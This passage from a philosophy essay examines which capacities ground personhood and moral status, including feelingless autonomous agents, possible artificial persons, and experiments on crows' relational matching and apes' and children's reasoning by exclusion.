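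Frankfurt's distinction helps explain why we might hold one addict responsible in a way we wouldn't hold the other, but it is less clear why the distinction should affect how much protection they have. Killing the addict who has no view about the addiction seems just as wrong as killing the one who hates it. If a person is a being with the fullest moral status, Frankfurt's condition looks too demanding, and so do Dennett's later conditions, since most people think a baby doesn't need to meet them to have that status.

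Dennett doesn't think the six conditions are sufficient for personhood, even together. He argues that the concept of a person is an ideal nobody fully meets, and that any cutoff short of it would be arbitrary. He thinks doubts about someone's personhood are most serious when they have done wrong, because the evidence that they acted knowingly and freely is also evidence that they fall short of the ideal. This makes personhood a poor basis for a status that all persons are supposed to have equally.

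### Tooley on wanting to go on living

Michael Tooley connected self-awareness directly with protection from being killed, without requiring accountability. In "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972), he used "person" to mean a being with a serious right to life. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A right to something protects a desire for it. If you have a right to your car, others must not take it from you when you want to keep it.
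2. So a being can have a right to life only if it can want to continue existing as a subject of experiences.
3. It can want this only if it has the concept of itself as something that continues through time.
4. So a being that lacks this concept has no right to life.

Tooley had to qualify the first step because people keep their rights while they are asleep, or if someone has conditioned them not to want what they have a right to. Under the qualified argument, an animal such as a crow could have a right not to suffer, because it can want pain to stop without any concept of its own future.

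The second step is doubtful, though. A crow that has hidden a nut for later wants to eat it, and killing the crow ensures that it never will. The crow can lose everything it wants without being able to think that it will exist tomorrow. Tooley could say that this gives us some reason not to kill the crow, but a weaker one than a right to life would. That may be correct, but then the difference between the crow and a human being seems to depend on how much each has to lose, as well as on whether each has the concept of a continuing self.

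### Self-awareness without reflection

Rowlands starts from Locke's definition of a person and assumes that persons must be aware of themselves. In reflective self-awareness, one thinks about one's own body or mind. Psychologists test for one form of it by marking an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and watching whether it uses the mirror to inspect the mark. An animal that does so seems to think, of the body in the mirror, "This is me." Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans consistently pass, and researchers have claimed that a few other species do too.

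Rowlands argues for another kind of self-awareness, which does not require the animal to think about itself. Suppose someone arrives at a long meeting and spots an empty chair. The chair looks like something to sit on, but it would not look that way to someone twelve inches tall, or to someone who had come to fetch a red chair. Rowlands concludes that a person who sees the chair this way is aware of their body and their goal, even though they are attending only to the chair. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, he calls this pre-reflective self-awareness.

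A dog can also be pre-reflectively aware of itself. When it sees another dog that it has met before, it may be playful or tense, depending on how the last meeting went. It must remember something like "this is familiar", but it needn't think "I have seen this dog before", which is a thought about itself. According to Rowlands, the dog is pre-reflectively aware of itself now because, if it gained the ability to think about itself, remembering that this is familiar would guarantee that it was at least disposed to think "I have seen this dog before."

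Rowlands also argues that reflection could never be what makes a mental life belong to a single subject:

1. Take four thoughts: that the sky is blue, that it will rain later, that I will take the boat to the island, and that I will go snorkeling early. They might all be one person's thoughts, or they might be divided between two people.
2. Suppose that what makes them one person's thoughts is a fifth thought, to the effect that the other four belong together.
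3. The fifth thought might itself belong to someone else, so something has to connect it with the other four.
4. A sixth thought would raise the same question, and so on.

Pre-reflective awareness avoids this problem because it is part of each experience, not a further thought about it. Rowlands concludes that anything with a unified mental life is a person, and that any animal that experiences things *as* something, such as a chair as a place to sit, has such a life.

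The argument against reflection as the source of unity is convincing, but philosophers can require reflection for other reasons. Dennett and Frankfurt use it to explain how someone can be responsible, and Locke also tied being a person to answering for past actions. A dog could have a unified mental life and still be unable to answer for anything it does.

Rowlands's conditional is also open to question. A phone that recognizes its owner's face registers something as familiar, and if we gave it the ability to think about itself, it might well think "I have seen this face before." This doesn't make the phone aware of itself now. Rowlands would say that the phone has no conscious experience, but then the argument depends mostly on consciousness and little on the conditional. Rowlands also defends a claim about persons in the metaphysical sense and explicitly sets the moral sense aside. It would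 take a further argument to show that a dog's unified mental life gives it the same protection as a human being.

### Persons as members of a community

In "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962), Sellars argued that to think of a being as a person is to think of it as bound up with oneself in a network of rights and duties. More fundamentally, it is to think of that being and oneself as actual or potential members of a community whose members see themselves as members. The widest such community consists of those who can have meaningful discourse with one another. Sellars allowed that a dolphin or a Martian could belong.

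Sellars thought that a community's principles are its most general shared intentions, of the form "We shall do actions of this kind in these circumstances." A shared intention requires more than everyone having the same private intention. Suppose everybody on a street intends to keep quiet after ten, each only to avoid a fine. They don't yet have the thought "We shall keep quiet after ten", which would give them a standard to hold one another to. He added that people don't really share a community intention unless it shows up in their own private intentions where relevant.

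On this view, calling someone a person both describes them and expresses an intention about how we shall treat one another. A complete scientific account of a rat's inner maps would therefore not settle whether the rat is a person. This conflicts with the personhood version of the attitude criterion, on which being a person follows from facts about a being's representations.

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, distinguishes sentience, which is being awake and aware, as cats are, from sapience, the understanding that comes with grasping reasons. His example is a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" when it sees something red. In a passage quoted in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (O'Shea, 2018), Brandom explains that the parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying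 "That's colored". So the parrot can reliably say "That's red" without having the concept of red.

Like Sellars's rat, the parrot shows that responding reliably is not enough for having a concept, but not that only members of a linguistic practice can make inferences. If the dog in the hallway really ruled out the first door, it treated one possibility as excluding another, which is the kind of connection the parrot fails to make. Brandom would reply that the dog's transitions are not inferences in his sense, because nobody can hold the dog to what follows from them.

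Some philosophers influenced by Sellars are less strict. Kalpokas (2018), in *Percepción y mentes animales*, reports that John McDowell thinks it goes against common sense to treat an animal's awareness of danger like iron's tendency to rust in damp air. McDowell says that animals can respond to reasons, though not to reasons *as such*. An animal that sees a predator has a reason to run, but it can't hold back and ask whether it should. A driver who turns right at a sign without thinking can still explain the turn afterward. Kalpokas goes further and argues that some animals take part in the space of reasons even though they cannot justify what they believe or do.

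Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, treats the ability to answer for one's beliefs as the mark of reflective self-consciousness. A cat may learn to expect food when it hears a tin opener, but according to Rousse it doesn't judge that the sound means food. It can't ask whether the inference is good, or withdraw its expectation because the evidence shows it was wrong. Rousse thinks people can scrutinize their beliefs when something goes wrong or somebody challenges them, though they don't do so all the time. The cat will presumably stop coming if the sound is no longer followed by food, so its expectations do respond to evidence. But it can't treat its earlier expectation as a claim that it made and now withdraws. This inability seems relevant to whether we can hold the cat accountable, but much less relevant to whether we may hurt it.

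### Whether status can depend on recognition

If being a person depends on how others treat you, it may seem that they can take away your moral status by treating you badly. Laitinen (2007), in *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, raises this objection to accounts that make recognition a condition of personhood and give moral status only to persons. Suppose a racist community consistently refuses to recognize some of its members. On such an account, those members are not persons and lack the moral status of persons, so the refusal does not wrong them. But this refusal is one of the wrongs of racism.

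Laitinen proposes the reverse order, in which capacities come before recognition. A being's capacities, such as self-consciousness and the ability to respond to reasons, give others reasons to respect it, and recognizing it means responding to those reasons. Recognition can still be part of being a person in the full sense. An enslaved woman lacks the social standing that full personhood involves, but she has these capacities, so others owe her that standing whether or not they grant it.

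Laitinen counts Dennett among the targets of this objection, which is only partly fair. For Dennett, something is an intentional system if taking the intentional stance toward it would succeed, whether or not anyone takes it. The slaveholder who threatens and bargains with the woman already relies on her beliefs and desires. But Dennett also writes that creatures are not persons to the extent that justice is missing from their dealings with one another, which seems to count against the personhood of the victims of injustice as well as those who commit it.

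Followers of Sellars can point out that he included *potential* members of the community. The enslaved woman could take part in meaningful discourse, so she is a potential member no matter what the slaveholder thinks. This protects her, but only by appealing to what she is able to do, which comes close to Laitinen's own view. It doesn't protect a crow unless we count abilities the crow doesn't yet have. Tooley imagined a chemical that would make a kitten develop a mind like a human's, and argued that the mere possibility of injecting it gives the kitten no right to life. Laitinen thinks potential capacities matter, especially since children develop theirs only if others treat them in the right way, but compares a potential person to a prince, who does not yet have the rights of a king.

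A more promising view is that persons have duties to beings who are not persons. A community could adopt the principle "We shall not torment crows" without admitting crows as members. But if the duty exists only because the community adopted it, a community that never did so would do nothing wrong by tormenting crows, and Laitinen's objection returns. The duty has to depend on something about the crow. Rousse, for example, treats the capacity for experience as enough to make a being a moral patient, and requires reflective self-consciousness only for moral agency. If that is right, membership in a practice can determine who is accountable even though beings outside the practice can also matter morally.

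If status depends on capacities, it is hard to explain why all persons are supposed to have equal status, since some are more rational or self-aware than others. Laitinen suggests that there is a threshold, and that a norm of equality requires us to ignore differences above it. Similarly, if you have promised to help a friend move on Saturday, you shouldn't reconsider because something slightly better comes up. The norm explains how people with different abilities could be equals, but not where the threshold should be, and Dennett's worry about an arbitrary passing grade applies here too.

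### A being that cannot represent its own inferences

The deer in the earlier example passes from "smoke here" to "fire nearby" without representing any link between them, as in what Sellars called a Humean system. Dennett could count it as an intentional system. It might even be capable of reciprocity, since knowing what a rival wants is different from knowing why smoke is evidence of fire. But it could not discuss its reasons with anyone, or with itself, so it would not be a person.

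The deer is probably a wanton on Frankfurt's account, but not because of how it makes inferences. In principle, a creature could want to be rid of its fear without ever thinking about whether one belief supports another. Tooley's requirement is also separate from a grasp of logic. The deer could have a right to life if it could think of itself as existing tomorrow, but not otherwise, even if it understood logic.

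Rowlands would count the deer as a person in the metaphysical sense as long as it experiences the smoke as smoke. Inference alone would not be enough, so a machine that made the same inferences without experience would not qualify. Sellars's 1962 account excludes the deer because the deer cannot share the intentions of a community. Brandom would go further and deny that the deer has the concept of smoke, so he would reject step 1 of the argument as well as the personhood version of step 3.

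Laitinen holds that acting on intentions and having feelings are not enough to make a being a person, so the deer does not qualify. But Laitinen also considers the view that personhood has no moral importance of its own, and that each underlying capacity gives us reasons separately. On that view, we could ask directly what the deer's ability to make inferences contributes. Laitinen says capacities can matter because they create new ways for a being's life to go well or badly. A deer that can infer that there is a fire can fear flames it cannot see. It is harder to say what the same ability would contribute in a being that could not be afraid.

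## Whether thinking without feeling can matter morally

A crow that finds its nut gone may be upset, and a deer that infers there is a fire may be afraid. Sentientists think such feelings explain why what happens to these animals matters for their own sake. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers traces this view to Bentham and Singer. Singer thinks only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests. If he is right, beliefs and desires without feelings are not enough for moral status, and step 3 of the argument is false.

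Sentientists can agree that desires matter, but only those that involve feelings about their objects. A woman who hopes for a promotion looks forward to it, would be pleased to get it and would be sorry to lose it, and all this is true even when she isn't thinking about work. Sentientists therefore needn't say that a frustrated desire is bad only once its owner feels disappointed, which would be hard to accept if the crow is worse off as soon as somebody steals its nut. A being that could never feel anything might still pursue goals, but on this view it would not be better or worse off for reaching or missing them.

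### The radio man

Warren Quinn's radio man is a useful test of this view. Whenever the man sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. He gets no pleasure from turning radios on and sees no good in it. Quinn thinks the urge may explain why the man turns on a particular radio, but it "does not make the act sensible".

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, point out that the man's actions are not reflexes. He will go into a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. So he has representations that support inference and guide his actions. On a dispositional theory like Stalnaker's, he also wants the radios to be on. But if someone locked him out of a room full of silent radios, it is hard to see what he would have lost. Quinn was asking whether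 the man has a reason to turn on radios, not how others should treat him. Still, if he has no reason to turn them on, it is unclear why anyone should, for his sake, let him do it.

Philosophers disagree about what the radio man lacks. Quinn thinks he lacks the thought that turning on radios is good in some way. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks a feeling of attraction, and conclude that without one he has no desire to turn on radios at all. They argue that people can feel drawn to something they know to be worthless, and that this gives them some reason to pursue it, so a belief about value isn't necessary. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) thinks that either a feeling or a judgment of value can make an action sensible, which seems right. Someone who volunteers at a dog shelter because she loves being with the dogs has a reason that the radio man lacks, and so does someone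 who finds it boring but goes because he thinks dogs deserve company.

A dispositional desire, then, is just a tendency to bring something about, while an affective desire involves feelings about its object. People can also want something because they judge it to be good, whether or not they have any feelings about it. This makes trouble for the status version of the attitude criterion. A crow presumably doesn't judge that nuts are worth having. If its desire for a nut matters in a way that the radio man's urge does not, the likeliest reason is that the crow feels something about the nut. (Someone could say instead that the crow needs food to live. But an oak needs water to live, so this would make the need important and not the desire.)

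### Vulcans and zombies

Beings that make judgments of value but have no feelings are a harder case for sentientists. Chalmers imagines such beings and calls them philosophical Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They consciously see, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. They can still devote themselves to science because they judge it to be important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. If he is right, feelings are not necessary even for full moral status.

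Chalmers supports this judgment with an argument about people whose feelings are all very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is odd that a Vulcan, who differs from them only slightly, should not matter at all. If they matter much less, then real people with weaker feelings also matter less than others, which Chalmers finds monstrous. A sentientist can reply that any requirement for moral status makes some small difference important. Chalmers himself leans toward the view that consciousness is necessary, so he has to accept that the small difference between a being with one very faint experience and a being with none is important.

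To support that view, he asks what we should do if a runaway trolley must hit either a conscious human or a philosophical zombie. He is sure we should save the human, and fairly confident that we should do so even if it means killing five zombies. But he is unsure how to choose between a conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because there is some chance zombies matter. These judgments suggest that consciousness matters a great deal, but they are much weaker evidence that a being without it doesn't matter at all.

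### An autonomous agent without feelings

Mogensen doubts that consciousness alone could make it wrong to kill a Vulcan. He imagines an animal fixed to the sea floor whose entire mental life is a low, muffled tone. The animal is conscious, but it seems to matter hardly more than an unconscious organism growing next to it. He thinks that killing a Vulcan would instead be wrong because Vulcans are autonomous, which means roughly that they govern themselves by their own judgment.

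He describes an autonomous agent, Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She meets these conditions:

- She can reflect rationally on what to do and is not simply led by impulses. (This may include having the desires about desires that Frankfurt required.)
- She makes judgments about what is good or what she ought to do, and they guide her behavior.
- Her judgments are reasonably accurate and consistent, and she responds to them appropriately.
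- She is good at finding out the relevant facts about the world, her options and their likely results.
- Nobody has manipulated her in a way that undermines her control over her own mind, for example by implanting values that she cannot give up.

Mogensen claims that these conditions together are enough for autonomy, not that each is necessary. None of them mentions feelings.

He then argues that if Artemis has no feelings, nothing can be good or bad for her. Hedonism clearly implies this, and so does the desire theory of welfare if the desires that count are affective ones, as Heathwood's pizza case suggests. Many goods on objective lists, such as loving relationships and the appreciation of beauty, also involve feeling. Mogensen also argues more generally that what is good for people cannot leave them emotionally indifferent, and Artemis is emotionally indifferent to everything.

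The philosopher Dale Dorsey has a possible counterexample. Stan, a lawyer in a big city, judges that moving to a small town near his family would be good for him, but he is so burnt out that he feels nothing about the idea. Dorsey thinks that Stan nonetheless values small-town life. Mogensen replies that Stan is probably still fond of it, but burnout stops him from feeling that fondness. If Stan were instead full of energy in the city, but became glum and struggled to get out of bed whenever he visited the town, he would seem to be wrong that living there would be good for him.

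Mogensen's argument is less convincing about knowledge, another good on some of these lists. He suggests that Artemis might never fully believe anything and only have degrees of confidence, in which case she might not know anything. That may be enough, since he needs only one possible agent that is autonomous but has no welfare. But if knowledge is good for whoever has it, many agents otherwise like Artemis would know things and so have some welfare.

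One might also doubt that Artemis could act at all. On a view associated with Hume, beliefs move people to act only in combination with desires. Mogensen can accept this, because Artemis's judgment that something is good might also be a desire, though not an affective one. Another objection is that value judgments are emotions. Some philosophers think that emotions are judgments, but they mean judgments about particular subjects, made in a particular way, such as hastily and dogmatically, and Artemis can judge calmly.

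Mogensen thinks we can wrong Artemis even if nothing is good or bad for her. He relies on a distinction, also from Quinn, between concern for people's welfare and respect for their authority over their own lives. Suppose you secretly add meat to your vegan housemate's stew because you think she needs the protein. You wrong her even if you are right about the protein. She may be vegan for moral reasons rather than for her own good, so respecting her choice is not just a way of letting her look after her own welfare. Mogensen thinks we owe Artemis the same respect. We might not owe her help, though. We have some duty to give a man money for food he needs, but not for a donation to his church, even if he cares more about the church than about eating.

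The housemate has a welfare, so her case doesn't show that we owe respect to someone who has none. Mogensen uses the example of Vulcans to argue for that claim. He thinks it would be wrong to kill any number of them to give a hamster a juicy huckleberry, and that respect for autonomy explains why. Respect for autonomy would also explain why killing an unhappy person seems about as wrong as killing a happy one, although the happy person loses more.

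This is persuasive, but Vulcans are conscious. Mogensen leaves open whether an agent without any experience could be autonomous. One reason to doubt it is that autonomy requires rational beliefs, which may require experience. For example, people with blindsight can reliably guess whether an object is present in a part of their visual field where they see nothing, but they don't seem to be justified in believing that it is there.

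Artemis also has far more than beliefs and desires. A crow with no feelings could still believe there is a nut under the stone and be disposed to dig it up, but it couldn't ask whether it ought to. Mogensen's argument would not show that such a crow matters morally. If he is right, some thinking without feeling matters morally, but it is the kind philosophers usually require of persons, and the attitude criterion requires much less.

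### Artificial persons

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend a similar conclusion about AI, starting from Rawls's political conception of the person. Rawls wanted principles of justice that citizens could accept despite deep disagreements about religion and philosophy, so he defined a person without relying on any theory of the mind or soul. He held that anyone with two "moral powers" is a full and equal member of society. One power is having a sense of justice, and the other is being able to form and revise a conception of the good.

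Rawls contrasts people who act *from* the principles of justice with people who follow them only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that the problem with the second group is that they would stop following the principles if circumstances changed, not that they lack the right feelings. On this view, a system without feelings could act from the principles, and so have a sense of justice, if it could understand and apply them and would reliably keep to them even when breaking them would serve its interests. Researchers could test for this by simulating votes in which the system is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

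They argue that a conception of the good doesn't require feelings either. An artist might live for her work and care nothing for her own happiness, and Rawls would have to count this as a conception of the good. A system could devote itself to science in the same way and use money to buy computing power for its research. Some might object that the system would feel nothing when it succeeded. They reply that this kind of objection is meant to stop philosophers from telling people what is good for them, so using it to overrule the system's own considered view would be perverse. But the glum version of Stan suggests that someone's considered view can be wrong. Their better answer is that Rawls requires only that citizens have aims to pursue, not that achieving those aims makes their lives go better.

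The radio man is a problem for any account that relies on dispositions. His urge to turn on radios would be no more sensible if he acted on it in all circumstances, whatever he had to give up. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that an artificial person could also explain, defend and revise its aims. This is a good reply, but it again requires much more than beliefs and desires.

They also explain why they would not require sentience as well. Suppose a system has both moral powers but no feelings, and an upgrade then gives it as much sentience as a shrimp. If persons must be sentient, the upgrade raises the system from the moral standing of a chair to that of an equal citizen, which seems far too large a change for so little feeling. A sentientist could require richer feelings than a shrimp has, but that might exclude a human being with unusually weak feelings, and the state would have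 to inspect people's inner lives to decide who is a person.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that current AI systems have the two powers partly because language models, though they can discuss theories of justice at a high level, don't act on moral principles consistently. The idea that today's systems could pursue a conception of the good as a person does over a lifetime is, they think, fanciful. They expect systems to have these powers only if developers deliberately design them that way. They compare four responses to the possibility:

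- **Revise** Rawls's account by adding a sentience requirement, while trying to keep it neutral between contested theories.
- **Reject** the account in favor of one that openly takes a side on what the mind of a person must be like.
- **Extend** to artificial persons the same rights and duties that human beings have.
- **Rethink** what persons owe one another in a society that includes such different kinds of person.

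They tentatively prefer to rethink. Revising the account would bring in the disputes about consciousness that Rawls designed it to avoid, and rejecting it would mean giving up on terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. Simply extending human rights to artificial persons would ignore large differences between them and humans. For instance, an artificial person might make many copies of itself and then merge them, so it is unclear how many votes it should have.

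Admitting such systems as citizens may not be neutral either. Some citizens think nobody can wrong a being without feelings, yet they would have to accept such a being as an equal with a claim to a fair share of society's wealth. Rawls could avoid this dispute because he was writing about a society of human beings. Even if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right about citizenship, such a system might not have the fullest moral status, because terms of fair cooperation may not settle who matters for their own sake.

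### Whether feeling pain already requires thought

Thinking and feeling may be less separate than these cases suggest. Francescotti points out that, on one popular theory of consciousness, even a conscious pain requires an attitude:

1. Suppose that what makes a being an object of moral concern is that it consciously feels pain.
2. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious only if its subject has a suitable thought about it, such as the belief that one is in pain.
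3. So a being can consciously feel pain only if it has such thoughts.
4. These thoughts are propositional attitudes. So a being must have attitudes to be an object of moral concern on this ground.

If Davidson is also right that having one attitude requires having many, then even feeling a pain takes a great deal of thought.

The obvious objection is that this would exclude animals that plainly suffer. When a dog with a broken leg whimpers and won't let anyone touch the leg, we can be much more confident that the dog is in pain than that it has a belief about its pain. The same is true of a newborn baby. This is a good reason either to reject the theory or to make the required thought very simple. Francescotti notes that on some versions the thought doesn't use the concept of a mental state, and might just be "This is occurring." A dog could more easily think that, but it is hard to see how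 the thought could turn an unfelt state into pain.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that attitudes are necessary for pain to matter. Attitudes might matter only because they make the feeling possible, so the argument doesn't establish the attitude criterion.

### Whether consciousness has special moral weight

Carruthers, who gives frustrated desire more moral weight than feeling, imagines a man called Phenumb. As Chalmers reports, Phenumb can feel pain but has no feelings connected with his desires, and Carruthers argues that he has moral status. A sentientist can agree, because Phenumb can still feel pain. The case is more of a problem for the view that a desire matters only if it involves feelings of its own.

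Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, makes a more general argument that consciousness probably has no special moral weight. One way to set it out is as follows:

1. The mind consists entirely of ordinary physical processes.
2. Consciousness doesn't seem physical when we attend to it. A pain, for example, seems to have a raw quality that no description of nerve cells could capture.
3. So either consciousness does not exist, or it exists but is not what it seems to be.
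4. If it does not exist, it cannot make anything matter.
5. If it is not what it seems to be, then introspection misleads us about it. But introspection is our main reason for giving it special weight, since we only have to attend to a pain to find it obviously bad.
6. So we probably have no good reason to give consciousness special weight.

If the mind is physical, there may be no sharp line between conscious and unconscious states, which would make consciousness a poor basis for a sharp moral distinction. Kammerer compares appeals to sentience with appeals to the will of God, which people agreed they must obey while disagreeing widely about what it was.

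Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that if nothing is conscious but some things have moral status, consciousness can't be necessary for moral status. This would be a serious problem for sentientists, though many of them will reject the possibility that consciousness does not exist.

The best reply to Kammerer is to his fifth step, since introspection could be wrong about what a pain is but right that it is bad. A woman with a toothache may be sure, wrongly, that her pain isn't a physical process, but this mistake gives her little reason to doubt that the toothache is bad. To make her doubt it, Kammerer would have to show that the pain seems bad only because it seems to be more than physical. The point about blurred lines applies equally to beliefs, since Stich left their boundary vague too. Leonard Dung has also defended sentientism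 against Kammerer's argument, and Kammerer replies to him in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

Levy has a more practical reason for looking beyond consciousness. Commenting on work about insects and other arthropods, he argues that mental states that may have no felt quality can do much to ground moral standing, and that there is less room for doubt about whether animals have them. This would be an advantage if we already knew that such states matter, but being easier to detect doesn't make a state more important. The radio man's urge, for example, would be easy to detect by watching him, but that doesn't show that it matters morally.

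## Evidence of inference in animals and in people without language

Whatever turns out to matter morally, step 2 of the argument requires that some beings without language have representations that support inference. An experimenter looking for these needs some idea of what an inference is, and two philosophers have defined inference in ways that would exclude animals no matter how cleverly they behave.

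### What counts as an inference

José Luis Bermúdez credits animals with quite sophisticated thoughts but denies that they can use logical concepts such as "or" and "not". As Nelson explains, Bermúdez thinks that using such a concept requires understanding how the truth of a whole thought depends on the truth of its parts. For instance, "The ball is behind the left door or the right door" is true if either part is true. Understanding this means thinking about thoughts, which Bermúdez holds is possible only through language. If he is right, dogs do not reason that the ball is behind the left door or the right door, that it is not behind the left, and that it is therefore behind the right.

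Nelson replies that Bermúdez relies on a formal view of inference, on which inference depends on the arrangement of logical words and not on what the premises are about. Many inferences do depend on what the premises are about. People who infer "The washing will get wet" from "It is raining" rely on what they know about rain and washing, and neither sentence contains a logical word. Nelson adds that the formal view conflicts with experiments on how adults reason. In one well-known puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most do badly if the rule is about letters and numbers, but much better if it is about who may drink alcohol, although the two rules have the same form.

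This reply works well for the deer that takes smoke as a sign of fire, but less well for the dog in the hallway, since ruling out a door seems to require something like "or" and "not". Still, the dog might get the same result by updating an inner map of where the ball is likely to be. So Bermúdez could be right that logical concepts require language but wrong that animals don't make inferences.

Paul Boghossian holds that to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. He thinks this requirement separates inferring from merely being reminded of something. It is also meant to explain why we can criticize people for inferring badly. According to Nelson, Boghossian holds that only beings with language can take premises to support a conclusion.

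Nelson argues that "taking" serves neither of these purposes. It is certainly hard to say what taking is. If it is a further thought that the premises support the conclusion, it looks like one more premise, and Lewis Carroll's regress begins. If it is only a readiness to go from the premises to the conclusion, the deer may have it too.

Nelson's own account starts from Brandom's externalist approach to responsibility, which holds, roughly, that people can be answerable for a belief without grasping what justifies it. Nelson also argues that chimpanzees are answerable to one another in a simple way. A chimpanzee pant-grunts to signal submission to one of higher rank. Others can infer its place in the hierarchy from whether it grunts, and can hold it to that place. This suggests that chimpanzees answer to each other for their rank, but not that they answer for their conclusions about food or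 predators.

Step 2 requires less than either philosopher does. One of an animal's representations must lead to another that the first supports, including in situations new to the animal. Experimenters can look for this with tasks in which the inference and the animal's past rewards point to different choices.

### Matching by feature and matching by relation

Nelson's main evidence that some animals have concepts comes from card-matching tasks with birds. The bird sees a sample card between two others and has to pick the one that matches. In the simpler version, the right card shares a feature with the sample, such as size. In the harder version, the right card shares only a relation with the sample, such as when both cards show two items of different shapes.

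| Task | Sample | First choice | Second choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match by feature (size) | Large oval | Large triangle | Small triangle | First |
| Match by relation (shape) | Blue cross and green square | Yellow triangle and red circle | Yellow triangle and red triangle | First |

In the relational task, neither choice shares a shape or color with the sample. The first choice is correct only because its two shapes differ from each other, as the sample's do.

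Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, tested two hooded crows this way. They first trained the crows to match cards by color, shape and number of items. The crows then also succeeded with new cards, and with size, which they had never trained on. This matters because an animal can pass a small set of such trials by memorizing which layouts mean "go left". Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues (2015), in *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, got the same result with two orange-winged amazon parrots. One parrot needed 1,152 training trials and the other 1,876. Drawing on a later review, Nelson reports that the birds were right 79 percent of the time on new cards of the kinds they had trained on, and 82 percent of the time when only size matched.

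In the test that matters for Nelson, each session mixed 36 trials that the crows could solve by matching features with 12 that they could solve only by matching relations. On the relational trials both cups held mealworms, so the crows got food whichever card they chose and could not learn the answer from the rewards. Nelson reports that the birds scored 75 percent on the first kind of trial and 73 percent on the second, where guessing would give 50. The two crows alone averaged about 75 and 72 percent over eight sessions each with size, shape and color. They scored 78 percent on relational trials in the first sessions, so they did not need much practice. The weakest result was one crow's 61 percent on relations of color.

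Smirnova and colleagues' description of this success as spontaneous needs some qualification. Kroupin and Carey (2021), in *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample*, note that the birds had three rewarded trials for every relational one. In a rewarded trial, a bird might have to match a card showing two identical items with either an exact copy or a card whose items differed. Matching by relation also gives the right answer there, so the birds got food for choices that fitted the relation. Kroupin and Carey still think that the birds learned remarkably fast, if this is how they learned.

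#### Whether a map is enough

Nelson argues that picturing, Sellars's term for a causal correspondence between inner states and things, can explain matching by feature but not matching by relation. A bird's inner state for a large shape might carry a certain mark, just as names for red things are written in bold in Jumblese, Sellars's invented language. The bird could then match a sample by picking the card that produces a state with the same mark, without any concept of size or sameness.

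Suppose the bird's map places two marks far apart to show that the items they stand for differ. The map can then no longer use the distance between marks to show how far apart things are, which an animal needs to know to get around. Nelson conjectures that any other physical arrangement would have a similar problem.

Nelson also thinks that "same" and "different" are second-order concepts, which apply to other concepts and not directly to things. If someone hands you a deck and asks whether the cards are the same, you can't answer until you know whether the question is about color, suit or something else. So a bird that matches by relation must group its own ways of representing things, and Nelson counts this as having concepts.

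Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, report a rival explanation, suggested by Jennifer Vonk, that doesn't require the concepts "same" and "different". The crows may have seen each card as a single pattern. A card with two red shapes looks one-colored, and a card with a red shape and a green one looks two-colored. A crow could match one-colored cards with each other just as it had learned to match large shapes with large shapes.

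This suggestion also exposes a gap in Nelson's argument. Instead of using distance to show that a card is mixed, a map could add one mark for two-colored cards and another for two-shaped ones, as a road map can add a symbol for towns with a hospital. Nelson could reply that a bird sees a card as two-colored only by noticing that its colors differ. But a visual system might register how varied something is without any thought about difference, much as people see that a lawn is patchy without comparing its parts.

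Relational matching is therefore good evidence that crows and parrots notice fairly abstract patterns, but it doesn't show that they have second-order concepts. It would be stronger evidence of such concepts if a crow saw two items of the same *color* and chose a card with two items of the same *size*, since a mark for one-colored cards would not help it. The experimenters would also have to make the cards equally varied overall, so that the crow couldn't match them by how uniform they looked.

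Dymond and Stewart raise practical objections too. For example, the experimenter judged each choice by ear, and the crows might have heard the mealworms moving. Hearing them could have affected the training, but it can't explain the relational scores, because both cups held mealworms on those trials. Their more serious point is about relations that don't depend on how things look. If you tell a child that Mr. X is taller than Mr. Y, the child can work out that Mr. Y is shorter. In one experiment, five-year-olds, rhesus monkeys and baboons learned to choose certain colors when they saw certain line orientations. Only the children could then choose the right line when shown each color. Dymond and Stewart mention one sea lion that may have passed such tests, but no one had repeated that result when they wrote.

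Failing a test does not always mean lacking the ability. Four-year-olds usually fail relational matching, but Kroupin and Carey found that they did better than chance after eight trials of matching cards by number or size. None of those trials involved matching relations, so they are very unlikely to have given the children a new concept of sameness. More likely, they changed what the children thought the game was about. An animal that fails might likewise be attending to the wrong thing.

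### Reasoning by exclusion

The dog in the hallway seemed to use the ball's absence from one place as a reason to look in another, which is different from matching cards. In 2004 Josep Call tested this kind of inference with 30 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. He hid food in one of two cups, then either showed the apes that the other cup was empty or shook the empty cup, which made no noise. As a group they chose the cup with the food in both cases. Control tests suggested that they weren't simply avoiding any cup that stayed silent when shaken.

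With two cups, though, an ape might still just avoid the one it knows to be empty. In 2016 Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey separated this from inference by using four cups:

1. The experimenter hides one sticker in the first pair of cups and another in the second pair, so that the child can't see which cup of each pair holds it.
2. The experimenter shows the child that one cup in the first pair is empty.
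3. A child who only avoids the empty cup has no preference among the other three, and picks its partner about a third of the time.
4. A child who reasons by exclusion picks the partner, because it must hold a sticker, while each cup in the second pair is only as likely as not to hold one.

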